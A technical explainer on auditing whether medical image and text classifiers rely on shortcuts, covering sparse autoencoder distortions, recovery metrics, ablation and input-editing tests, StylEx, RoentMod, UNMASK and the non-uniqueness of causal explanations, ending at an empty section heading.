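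Hedging can make a classifier that relies on a shortcut appear to rely on the disease. An auditor who sees that the latent responds to every collapsed lung will label it "collapsed lung". On a patient with a drain, setting this latent to zero also removes 36% of the drain signal. The other 64% is in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so no latent represents it. If the classifier relies only on the drain, its output will still change when the auditor removes the "collapsed lung" latent, and the auditor may conclude that the classifier relies on the lung.

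In other toy models, Chanin and colleagues let the second feature occur without the first. When the features were positively correlated, a weak sparsity penalty led to hedging and a strong one prevented it. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't prevent this. An SAE with a latent for each feature learned both correctly despite the correlation.

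Real SAEs probably never have a latent for every feature. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging, where latents contain parts of features that lack their own latents, by adding 64 new latents to an SAE trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B and continuing training. If the old latents contained parts of the features that the new latents represent, their directions should shift along the new ones. This shift was far larger in narrow SAEs than in wide ones, but even with 65,536 latents it was larger than random directions would show. In one case, the old latent that shifted most along a new latent for web page stylesheets was one for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link stylesheets. An auditor can run the same test on a suspected shortcut by widening the SAE and checking whether the shortcut latent's direction moves.

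### The wrong number of active latents

Mixing also occurs when an SAE has enough latents but is limited to using too few at once. The average number of active latents per input is called L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a toy model with five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so the correct L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the feature they were correlated with. With negative correlations, the latents took on a negative part of that feature instead.

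In a larger model with 50 features and a correct L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 5. Its latents were badly mixed, but its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true features and the same L0. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. This undermines the common practice of choosing the SAE with the lowest error at a given sparsity, because when L0 is too low, that would mean rejecting the correct SAE.

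In the case of bird photographs, if L0 is too low, the latent for waterbirds includes some of the water feature, and the latent for landbirds probably includes a negative amount of it. There may be no latent for the background alone, even though the background affects most latents. Muting the waterbird latent would then change both the core feature (the bird) and the shortcut (the background).

To find a suitable L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest training SAEs at several values and comparing the average similarity between directions within each dictionary:

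$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Latents that share parts of the same features point in more similar directions, which raises $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the toy model with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the correct L0 of 11. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that point also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks that test whether a few latents can identify a known concept. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so much of the existing evidence on SAEs may come from latents that mix features.

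The measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one, because the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range. It needs no labels, so it would suit an archive of X-rays. Fel and colleagues' SAE for chest X-rays kept 64 latents active, and the results from language models don't show whether 64 is enough for an image encoder.

Setting L0 too high also does damage, though estimates of how much differ. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models, many latents stayed correct. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic experiment, in which TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of 128 features with 20 active latents but only 23.4% with 50. An auditor who is unsure what L0 to use could start training with a high value and lower it gradually. In the model with 50 features, lowering L0 from 20 to 11 gave the correct features, whereas raising it from 2 to 11 left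 many of them wrong.

### Splitting and absorption

The pressure to use few latents causes two further distortions. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, a latent for mathematics may be replaced by latents for geometry and topology. In feature absorption, a general latent does not activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent for American cities that does not activate on New York and Detroit, which have their own latents.

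A penalty on total activity would lead an SAE to do this. A patient with both a collapsed lung and a drain has the activation $f_1 + f_2$. Representing it with separate latents takes a total activity of $1 + 1 = 2$, while a single latent halfway between the two directions needs only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. With enough latents, training therefore pushes the SAE toward one latent for untreated collapse and another for collapse with a drain. Both look like legitimate signs of disease to an auditor, and neither represents the drain alone.

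Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, uses this kind of reasoning to derive a general rule. In an optimal dictionary under such a penalty, if one latent is active only when another is, the two must point in the same direction. An SAE's apparent lack of hierarchy may therefore come from the method rather than the network.

Auditors could also use the rule to check whether a dictionary still fits new data. Dorrell tested an SAE for the language model GPT-2 small and found no violations among 3,700 latents on the kind of text it was trained on, but did find violations on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia. An auditor who applies an SAE to another hospital's images could count violations in the same way.

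Hedging gets worse as an SAE gets narrower, while widening it worsens absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which did best in SAEBench at removing spurious correlations from Gemma-2-2B, reduce absorption by requiring small groups of latents to reconstruct the activation on their own. But each small group is in effect a narrow SAE, so hedging gets worse. No single weight on the smaller groups in the loss can cancel both distortions for every feature. Chanin and colleagues found that reducing this weight improved several benchmark scores, but not the score for removing spurious correlations.

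### Scoring recovery when the true factors are known

Researchers who develop these methods can test them on synthetic data with known factors. Three scores are common.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each true factor $z_j$ with one latent and averages the absolute correlations, using the best pairing. When there are $d$ factors and at least as many latents,

$$\text{MCC} = \max_\pi \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \big|\operatorname{Corr}(z_j, \hat{z}_{\pi(j)})\big|$$

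The disentanglement part of the DCI score (DCI-D) trains a model to predict each factor from all the latents and records how important each latent is for each factor. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of latent $i$'s importance that goes to factor $j$, the latent's score is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} p_{ij}\log_d p_{ij}$$

and DCI-D is the average over latents, weighted by their importance. With two factors, a latent that matters for only one of them scores 1, a 90:10 split scores 0.53 and an even split scores 0.

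The third score is the $R^2$ of a regression that predicts the factors from the latents. It measures whether the latents contain information about the factors, even if the latents mix the factors together.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested these scores on latents computed directly from known factors, so any failure came from the score rather than from training. Every score failed in at least one common situation, and several of those situations are typical of shortcut audits.

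Correlated factors inflate MCC. For example, two latents that follow $2c + s$ and $c + 2s$ each contain a large share of the wrong factor. If $c$ and $s$ are independent with equal variance, MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.8, MCC rises to 0.98, although the latents are just as mixed as before. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC approaches 1 for mixed latents as the correlation between the factors approaches 1. DCI-D does not give such mixtures a high score, but it can fall almost to zero even when the latents contain all the information about the factors.

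Missing factors can go unnoticed. When there are fewer latents than factors, MCC is averaged only over the matched pairs, so a method that recovers one factor out of ten gets a perfect score. $R^2$ reveals the loss if the factors are independent, but correlation between them can hide much of it. If a method recovers $c$ perfectly and loses a shortcut whose correlation with $c$ is 0.8, regression still explains 64% of the shortcut's variance, and the average $R^2$ is 0.82.

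SAEs also have many more latents than the number of factors in a typical test. For mixed latents, DCI-D rose misleadingly from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten. MCC was instead too low when several latents jointly encoded each factor. It fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the number of latents per factor grew, even though the latents still determined the factors completely.

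With too few samples, even random latents can get a high MCC, as in one setting where they scored 0.83. Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when the number of latents exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. Their formula for the score that noise can reach, roughly $\sqrt{2\ln m / n}$ for $m$ latents and $n$ samples, suggests that the number of samples matters much more than this ratio. For 4,096 latents, it gives about 0.4 with 100 images and 0.13 with 1,000. So an auditor who labels 100 X-rays for drains and searches 4,096 latents should expect to find one with a correlation of about 0.4 by chance. Shuffling the labels and repeating the search shows how high a correlation chance alone can produce, and testing the matched latent on a second set of labelled images shows whether the match was real.

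An auditor reading a paper about a new method should look for several scores, a baseline from random latents, and a separate result for the factor that serves as the shortcut.

### Provable recovery under a statistical model

Under strong enough assumptions, an SAE can provably find the true features. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) assume that each activation is a sum of a few true directions with non-negative weights. Their training method adjusts each latent's offset so that the latent is active at close to a target frequency, instead of penalising activity. They prove that a simplified version recovers every feature when the data fit their assumptions. The practical version, Group Bias Adaptation, gives different groups of latents different target frequencies. On a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, it learned more consistent features across runs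 than TopK did.

The proof is stronger than a stability result because it concerns the true features. But the method needs target frequencies that match the data. In a synthetic experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, the method recovered all the features when the targets covered the true frequencies, but only 3.9% of them when the targets did not. These frequencies are unknown for a real classifier, so the auditor should try several sets of targets and check which latents recur.

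### The atomic features theory

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) proposes a more ambitious theory. It assumes that a model's representation of any input is an exact sum of at most $k$ directions, called atoms, from one fixed dictionary. If the inputs include a rich enough variety of atom combinations, no other dictionary can describe the representations with fewer active features per input. A smaller dictionary can describe them exactly only by using at least twice as many features for some inputs.

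Their main result concerns SAEs too small to hold every atom. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. A well-trained SAE with $m$ latents and a suitable L0 approximately recovers every atom with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and the list of recovered atoms gets longer, starting with the most common. This offers a charitable explanation for instability. A latent that appears in only one run may be a real but rare feature that the other run had no room for.

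Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn text into vectors, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while the directions from principal component analysis never overlapped by more than 15%. Some general features that had split in medium-sized SAEs reappeared in the largest ones. For example, a latent for words beginning with "a" split into latents for "ab", "ap" and similar openings, then returned alongside them in larger SAEs.

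These results are good evidence that SAEs find structure that does not depend on a particular run or dataset, but weaker evidence that the latents are clean. Peng and colleagues counted a match at a cosine of 0.7, and the hedged latent in the X-ray example has a cosine of 0.96 with the true direction for a collapsed lung, so it would match a clean latent. Comparing SAEs of different widths is still a stricter test than comparing seeds, because hedging changes with width, but the auditor should check whether the direction shifts within each matched pair as well as counting the pairs.

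If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the guarantee covers on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ atoms, or a few hundred out of 131,072, up to an unknown constant. Simulations recovered many more. Dorrell's analysis suggests that width alone has limits. Under a penalty on total activity, the latents of an extremely wide dictionary keep splitting until each data point can have its own. This is compatible with the guarantee, because Peng and colleagues fix the number of active latents and exclude dictionaries whose directions nearly coincide. Together, the results imply that a larger SAE helps only if its sparsity is right.

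Shortcuts should mostly meet the condition on frequency. A shortcut has to be common in the training data to be useful to a model, so an SAE trained on those data should have room for it. Correlation is again the difficulty, because no SAE, however large, can separate two atoms that always occur together. The main theorem requires each atom to appear without any given other atom in some minimum share of cases.

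Peng and colleagues have a second theorem for hierarchies, in which one atom occurs only with another, as a drain does with a collapsed lung. It guarantees latents that are active on the right inputs, but not the right directions. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the directions for collapse and drain, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are their strengths, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1)$$

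The two sides have the same active latents on every X-ray, so labels for drains can't distinguish them. They give different results when the auditor edits the activation. On the right-hand side, setting the drain latent to zero removes the drain but also strengthens the signal for collapse by $\lambda z_2$. A classifier that uses only the lung would change its output, and the auditor would wrongly report that it relies on the drain. Paired X-rays from before and after insertion would also help, because the difference between their activations gives the drain's direction without the collapse.

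## Testing whether the model relies on a factor

An auditor who has found a clean latent for the chest drain knows that the classifier encodes the drain. To learn whether the diagnosis depends on it, the auditor has to change the drain and rerun the classifier. The auditor can make the change in the X-ray or in the classifier's activations, and the two tests can give different results.

### Features that are encoded but have no effect

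Take a layer whose activation is $a = c\,u + s\,v$, where $c$ is the strength of the signs of a collapsed lung, $s$ is the strength of the drain, and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit directions. If the rest of the classifier computes $w \cdot a$ with $w = 2u$, its output is

$$w \cdot a = 2c$$

The dot product $v \cdot a = s$ recovers the drain exactly from this activation, but deleting the drain from the activation doesn't change the classifier's score. A correlation with the score doesn't show that the classifier relies on the drain either. If $c$ and $s$ have a correlation of 0.8, then so do $s$ and $2c$, and a plot of the drain latent against the score will show a strong relationship even though the classifier ignores drains.

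A classifier can sometimes predict a factor from the activations of an untrained network, even though the network has not learned to use that factor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with the language model BERT, using random weights. A simple classifier trained on the activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted their sentiment to some extent, because random weights pass on some information about the input. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which brain regions of a dead salmon seemed to respond to the emotions in photographs of people, because the analysis did not correct for the number of regions tested.

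Reliance is a difference between two outputs:

$$\Delta = f(c, s') - f(c, s)$$

The edit has to change only the drain and whatever the drain itself affects. The lung, the patient's position and the exposure, for example, have to stay the same. Suppose an edit removes the drain but also makes the lung look a little healthier, which lowers $c$ by 0.3. The output of the classifier above then falls by 0.6, and the auditor blames the drain for an effect that comes entirely from the lung.

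### Editing the input and ablating a latent

Editing the input measures the total effect of a visible change through every path in the network. The method doesn't need a correct dictionary of latents, but somebody has to name the feature and have a way to change it without changing the rest of the image.

Ablating a latent means setting it to zero at one layer and recomputing everything after that layer. This measures only the part of the factor's effect that passes through that latent. Ablation doesn't require a realistic image, but if hedging has mixed two features in the latent, it removes some of both.

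The SAE's reconstruction error can also distort the result. Let $\hat a$ be the SAE's reconstruction of $a$. If the auditor passes the reconstruction through the rest of the classifier, $h$, with latent $k$ switched off, the measured change is

$$h(\hat a - z_k d_k) - h(a) = \big[h(\hat a) - h(a)\big] + \big[h(\hat a - z_k d_k) - h(\hat a)\big]$$

The first bracket has nothing to do with latent $k$. If the original output is 3.0, the output on the reconstruction is 2.2 and the output after the ablation is 2.1, then the latent accounts for 0.1 of the drop and the reconstruction error for 0.8. The remedy is to leave the unexplained part of the activation in place and subtract only the latent's own contribution:

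$$a' = a - z_k d_k$$

This prevents the error from counting as an effect, but any of the drain's signal that is in the unexplained part survives the ablation.

An ablation can also miss a feature that the network represents more than once. Suppose two latents both respond to the drain, each with strength 1, and the output is $\min(1, z_1 + z_2)$. Setting one latent to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0, as removing the drain from the image would. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work on language models in which other parts of the network compensated for an ablated component, which the researchers called the hydra effect. So a single-latent ablation that has no effect is only weak evidence that the model ignores the feature.

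Both tests can produce inputs or activations unlike any from training. This is sometimes unavoidable. If every collapsed lung in the training data had a drain, the auditor has to create an example without one to separate the two features, and such an example is realistic because untreated patients exist. Other differences are artifacts of the test, such as a visible seam around an edited patch or an activation that no real image would produce. These artifacts may activate a pathway through the network that plays no part in ordinary use. An auditor with a few X-rays of untreated patients can check whether the ablated activations resemble the ones those X-rays produce.

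Both tests are worth running where possible, because a disagreement between them can point to a problem with the latent. If the edit changes the output but the ablation doesn't, the SAE has probably missed part of the feature or split it over several latents. If only the ablation changes the output, the latent may contain something besides the drain.

### Ablating random factors of equal size

Almost any large enough change to an activation will change the output, so the effect of removing a latent means little without a comparison. Removing latent $k$ subtracts $z_k d_k$ from the activation. The dictionary directions have length one, so the size of this shift is $|z_k|$. A fair control makes a shift of the same size on the same images.

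Random directions are an easy control to beat. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the direction that the output depends on is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. A shift along a random direction therefore typically has about 1/28 of the effect of an equal shift along the output direction. Other latents that are active at a similar strength are a stricter control, because they lie in directions that the network uses. Vitry and colleagues' random control for image concepts matched the number of concepts removed, but not necessarily the size of the shifts.

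If the drain latent were no different from 20 random latents, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of having a larger effect than all of them. But an auditor who tests 100 irrelevant latents should expect about five to pass. To correct for this by dividing the 5% threshold by 100, the auditor would need at least 1,999 random draws per latent, and an SAE may not have that many latents of the right size. It is more practical to shortlist latents on one set of images and retest those few on another.

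Edits to the input need the same kind of control. DeGrave and colleagues compared their shoulder patch with 1,000 random patches. When a generative model makes the edit, the equivalent control is a sham edit, which passes the image through the generator without changing its content.

### Training a generator together with the classifier

StylEx, the method introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), looks for features to edit without anyone naming them first. It builds on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network in which a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. Numbers called style coordinates control the generated image, and many of them change one visible attribute each. An ordinary StyleGAN2 is trained without the classifier under audit, so it may never learn to generate the details that classifier depends on.

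StylEx therefore adds an encoder $E$ and the classifier $C$ to the training. The generator $G$ receives the encoded image and the classifier's output and produces a copy, $x' = G(E(x), C(x))$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + D_{KL}\big(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big)$$

The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ makes the copies realistic, and $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ is StyleGAN2's usual regularisation. The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ adds up the differences between the copy and the original in pixels, in a standard measure of perceived similarity, and in their encodings. The last term of the total loss penalises the generator when the classifier's output on the copy differs from its output on the original. If a copy of a diseased retina leaves out the signs of disease, this penalty is large even though few pixels change.

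A search called AttFind then looks for the style coordinates that matter for a class $y$:

1. Take images that the classifier assigns to other classes. For each one, shift every style coordinate up and then down, and record how the classifier's score for $y$ changes.
2. Average the changes over the images. Ignore any coordinate that raises the score in both directions, and choose the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
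3. Set aside the images on which this one change had a large effect, and repeat with the rest until no images remain or the list is long enough.

Every step intervenes on the classifier's input, whereas Müller and colleagues' procedure ranks latents by how they differ between labels. The researchers showed how much this difference matters in a comparison where they changed up to ten coordinates in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's decision flipped.

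| Classifier | Ordinary generator, coordinates that differ between labels | Ordinary generator, AttFind | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 15% | 58% | 91% |
| Species of wild cat | 12% | 19% | 67% |
| Cats or dogs | 1% | 16% | 25% |
| Age of a face, as people perceive it | 17% | 93% | 94% |
| Gender of a face, as people perceive it | 14% | 83% | 83% |

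On faces, nearly all of the gain comes from choosing coordinates by their effect on the classifier instead of by their association with the label. On retinas, the generator produced only healthy-looking images without the classifier. Flipping 94% of the decisions between cats and dogs took 40 coordinates, because the two animals differ in so many ways.

People could usually recognise the attributes. When shown animations of two coordinates, they picked the one that matched earlier examples 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. Everyone who described the top coordinate for perceived age used the word "glasses".

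A high flip rate shows that changing the chosen coordinates together is enough to change the decision, but not that each one matters. The name people give a coordinate may also cover only part of what it changes. The last term of the loss rewards any pattern that reproduces the classifier's output, including patterns too faint for a person to see. If an audit identifies "glasses" as a factor, a good check would be to run the classifier on photographs of the same people with and without glasses.

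### StylEx with a panel of medical experts

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight classifiers for eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. They ranked coordinates by the share of images in which changing the coordinate moved the predicted probability by more than 0.15. A panel of machine learning engineers, social scientists and clinical specialists then looked at the edited images and discussed what each coordinate showed and why it might help the classifier.

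Some results confirmed that the method worked. Spokes in the lens raised the predicted probability of a cataract, and an enlarged heart raised the predicted probability of an abnormal X-ray. Other results suggested that the classifiers may have relied on shortcuts. Thicker and denser eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. The same coordinate was associated with a higher predicted probability that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier had learned a confounder. The exposure of a chest X-ray also affected whether the classifier called it abnormal. The panel attributed this to hospitals often using portable machines, whose exposure varies more, for their sickest patients. The paper is inconsistent about whether over- or underexposure raised the prediction, so this finding needs checking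 before anyone acts on it.

Experts, too, can easily come up with explanations of this kind. In a classifier that predicted patients' race, a higher collarbone made "Black" less likely. Bedside X-rays tend to show the collarbone higher up, and the panel would have expected more of them among Black patients, so a higher collarbone should have made "Black" more likely. The panel then suggested that the training data had an unusual mix of patients, but left the question open.

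Lang and colleagues say that their method was not designed to assess causality, and it certainly cannot establish whether eyeliner and haemoglobin are causally related in patients. It can assess a coordinate's effect on the classifier, because the researchers changed the coordinate and measured the response. It remains uncertain whether the coordinate changes only eyeliner, since the study relies on the panel's visual judgement for this. The experts could also see the effects of some coordinates but not describe them. The method works best on standardised images such as X-rays, and training the generator takes a lot of data and computing power.

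### Adding a disease to a chest X-ray

When the auditor already has a feature in mind, a text prompt can specify the edit. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combines an existing generator of chest X-rays with a general tool for modifying images. Given a real X-ray and a prompt for a condition, it returns an X-ray of apparently the same patient with that condition. Two radiology readers examined 800 edited images and found 93% of them realistic. For the six conditions used in the later tests, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of cases.

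The researchers then edited X-rays without any findings to add one condition at a time, and ran four existing diagnostic models on them. They converted each model's output to a percentile of its usual predictions to make the models comparable. In all four, adding one condition changed the predictions for others. In ElixrB, a large general-purpose X-ray model, the predictions for pneumonia and for oedema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 points.

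Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another, but the edits also changed other parts of the image. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added oedema, and in 35% to 50% of those with each of the other conditions. A model that reports an enlarged heart on such images may be correct. Correct detection can't explain all the results, though, because the researchers report median changes, and a perfect detector's median would hardly move if fewer than half of the hearts were enlarged.

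The missing sham edit is a more serious problem. Only the altered images had passed through the generator. If it leaves a faint trace that the models associate with illness, their predictions will rise regardless of the prompt. Such a trace could explain why both large general-purpose models tended to report oedema whichever condition the edit had added. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edited images may contain changes that human readers can't see. Running the tool with a prompt for a normal X-ray would have measured the effect of such changes.

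They also trained a model on a mixture of real and edited images, and most of the unwanted effects disappeared, but the model could equally have learned to ignore traces of editing. Its AUROC on real X-rays from other hospitals improved for five of the six conditions, which is better evidence that it relied less on shortcuts. Because each edited image had only one added condition, the model also developed a tendency to underestimate other diseases when one was present.

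### Naming candidate features in code

With text, a program can confirm that an edit removed the feature. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses no latents. Instead, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The researchers keep the patterns associated with a label, correcting for the number of tests and repeating the test on held-out data.

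They then test whether a trained classifier uses each pattern. They first check that it overpredicts the associated label on examples that contain the pattern but for which that label is wrong. The language model GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The researchers confirm the removal with code and check the meaning with another language model. A pattern counts as used if its removal lowers the predicted probability of its label by a statistically significant amount that averages more than three percentage points. The researchers audited 100 rewritten examples and found that the correct label had stayed the same in 94.

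The main experiment used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that the model has to classify by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, relied on six. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected only BERT, although both models had learned from the same data. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplies the odds of a contradiction by ten. An analysis of the data alone could not have revealed these differences.

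The measured effects are upper bounds because, when several patterns occur in one example, the rewriting removes them together, and the effect measured for each pattern includes the effects of the others. In a separate experiment on toxic comments, BERT seemed to rely on all ten patterns when the researchers removed them together, but on only nine when they removed them one at a time.

In two collections of film reviews, five and eight patterns occurred often enough to test, and removing them changed BERT's sentiment predictions by less than one percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava treat this as the correct result, since words such as "wonderful" express the sentiment that the task is about. But a rewritten positive review has to remain positive, so it will usually contain other positive words, and a classifier that only counted positive words could give almost the same output.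 The test therefore shows only that the model doesn't depend on those particular patterns. It covered one model and one training run.

A pattern defined in code is exact, so no one can dispute what the auditor changed. But the method can't find anything that such code can't express, including topic, style and most of what matters in an image. Latents are better for discovering those. If a latent follows a simple pattern, though, an edit checked by code is the better test.

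### Explanations that do not intervene

Many popular tools explain a model without changing anything. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022) tested whether people could use three types of these tools to find a shortcut they had not been told about: heatmaps, rankings of influential training examples, and TCAV, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to concepts the user supplies.

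They planted the shortcuts themselves by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. To confirm that a model relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the linked class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if less than 10%.

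When the user knew what to look for, most of the tools could show reliance on the tag or the stripes, but they had trouble with the blur. Heatmaps also raised false alarms. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones almost 0. For models that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, simple gradient maps scored 0.65 if the model relied on the tag and 0.56 if it did not. For dog-breed classifiers, they scored 0.71 if the model relied on the tag and 0.76 if it did not. TCAV was less prone to false alarms.

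In one study, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. Among those who received no warning, the median rating for a classifier with a planted shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of the three types of explanation. The explanations made them slightly more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, had received a warning and also seen the TCAV results.

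None of these tools is a latent factor method, so the experiment doesn't show that people would fail with an SAE. A list of latents at least shows the auditor unsuspected features, which TCAV can't do. The experiment's design is still worth copying, and an auditor's judges should also see latents from a model known to be clean so that their false alarm rate can be measured.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each type of artefact, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. They used the explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on the other 60 models, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

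| Type of explanation | Accuracy on simple flat shapes | Accuracy on rendered 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the 3D shapes, heatmaps revealed the shortcut at least 98% of the time, even for artefact-free images from an unrelated class, where a person would see nothing unusual.

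This shows that the information exists, but it does little to help an auditor find an unknown shortcut. The classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models with the same artefact it had to detect, so only the human observer lacked prior knowledge. Training on altered images may also change a model in ways unrelated to reliance, and the classifier could detect those changes. A detector that worked on types of artefact absent from its training would be much more useful.

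### Several explanations can pass the same causal tests

Interventions avoid these problems, but they don't always single out one account of how a model works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$".

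One way to test an explanation is to cut out part of the network, called a circuit, and run it alone. In one small network, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit in terms of logical steps.

In the other test, researchers propose an algorithm and assign its intermediate steps to groups of neurons. If a group is supposed to compute "$a$ or $b$", they replace its activations with those from a different input and check whether the output changes exactly as the algorithm predicts. They tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, under a total of 159 different assignments.

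As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not make the interpretation unique. These are toy networks, and nobody can list every interpretation of a large one. But in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so size by itself doesn't seem to make the interpretation unique.

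In an audit, a successful ablation therefore doesn't prove the auditor's explanation of the result. An auditor may show that removing a latent changes the diagnosis and describe a path from the drain through that latent to the output, but a colleague may describe a different path that passes the same tests.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, with stated assumptions and a margin of error. Whoever gives an explanation $e$ should specify which questions $q$ it has to answer about the model, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure a wrong answer. The quality of the explanation is then its average error,

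$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D\big(q(\text{model}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where $q(\text{model})$ is the answer that the model itself gives under the intervention, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference. The explanation is identifiable if only one admissible candidate has the lowest error. If several do, the honest result is the whole set.

The paper distinguishes two causes of ambiguity. With probes and SAEs, the main problem is that too many explanations fit the same observations, and restricting the admissible ones can help. Ablations are ambiguous mainly because networks contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient, so a wider range of interventions is needed. Dropping awkward questions never reduces ambiguity, because any explanation that perfectly fits the answers to all the questions also fits the answers to those that remain. The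 paper also recommends comparing each finding with the same analysis of deliberately altered versions of the model, for example with one block of weights randomised. Reports should then state which alternative explanations the result rules out and which it leaves open.

### Causal claims that remain identifiable

If several explanations perfectly predict the results of the same tests, their predictions for those tests agree. The 85 circuits for XOR, for example, imply different internal steps but give the same output for every input. An auditor can therefore make firm claims about the effects of particular interventions without knowing the mechanism behind them.

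The safest claim is about how often a specified edit changes the model's output on a specified set of images. If removing the drain from 200 X-rays changes the diagnosis in 60 of them, the rate is 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points for similar X-rays. This claim depends on the edit, which other people can inspect, and not on any dictionary of latents.

The effect of subtracting $z_k d_k$ from an activation is equally well defined, but attributing it to the drain requires evidence that the direction $d_k$ represents the drain. When two latents mix the drain and the lung, the effect of removing the activation's component in the plane they span is still unambiguous, because it doesn't depend on the choice of axes within that plane. However, how much of that effect is assigned to the drain and how much to the lung does depend on the axes.

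Showing that a model relies on a feature is easier than showing that it doesn't. If the model gives different diagnoses for two images that differ only in the drain, the drain matters for at least one patient. If the diagnosis stays the same within each of 200 such pairs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the drain changes the diagnosis in less than about 1.5% of cases with patients and drains like those in the sample. A kind of drain missing from the sample could still change the diagnosis.

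## Deciding whether a factor is a shortcut or a legitimate feature

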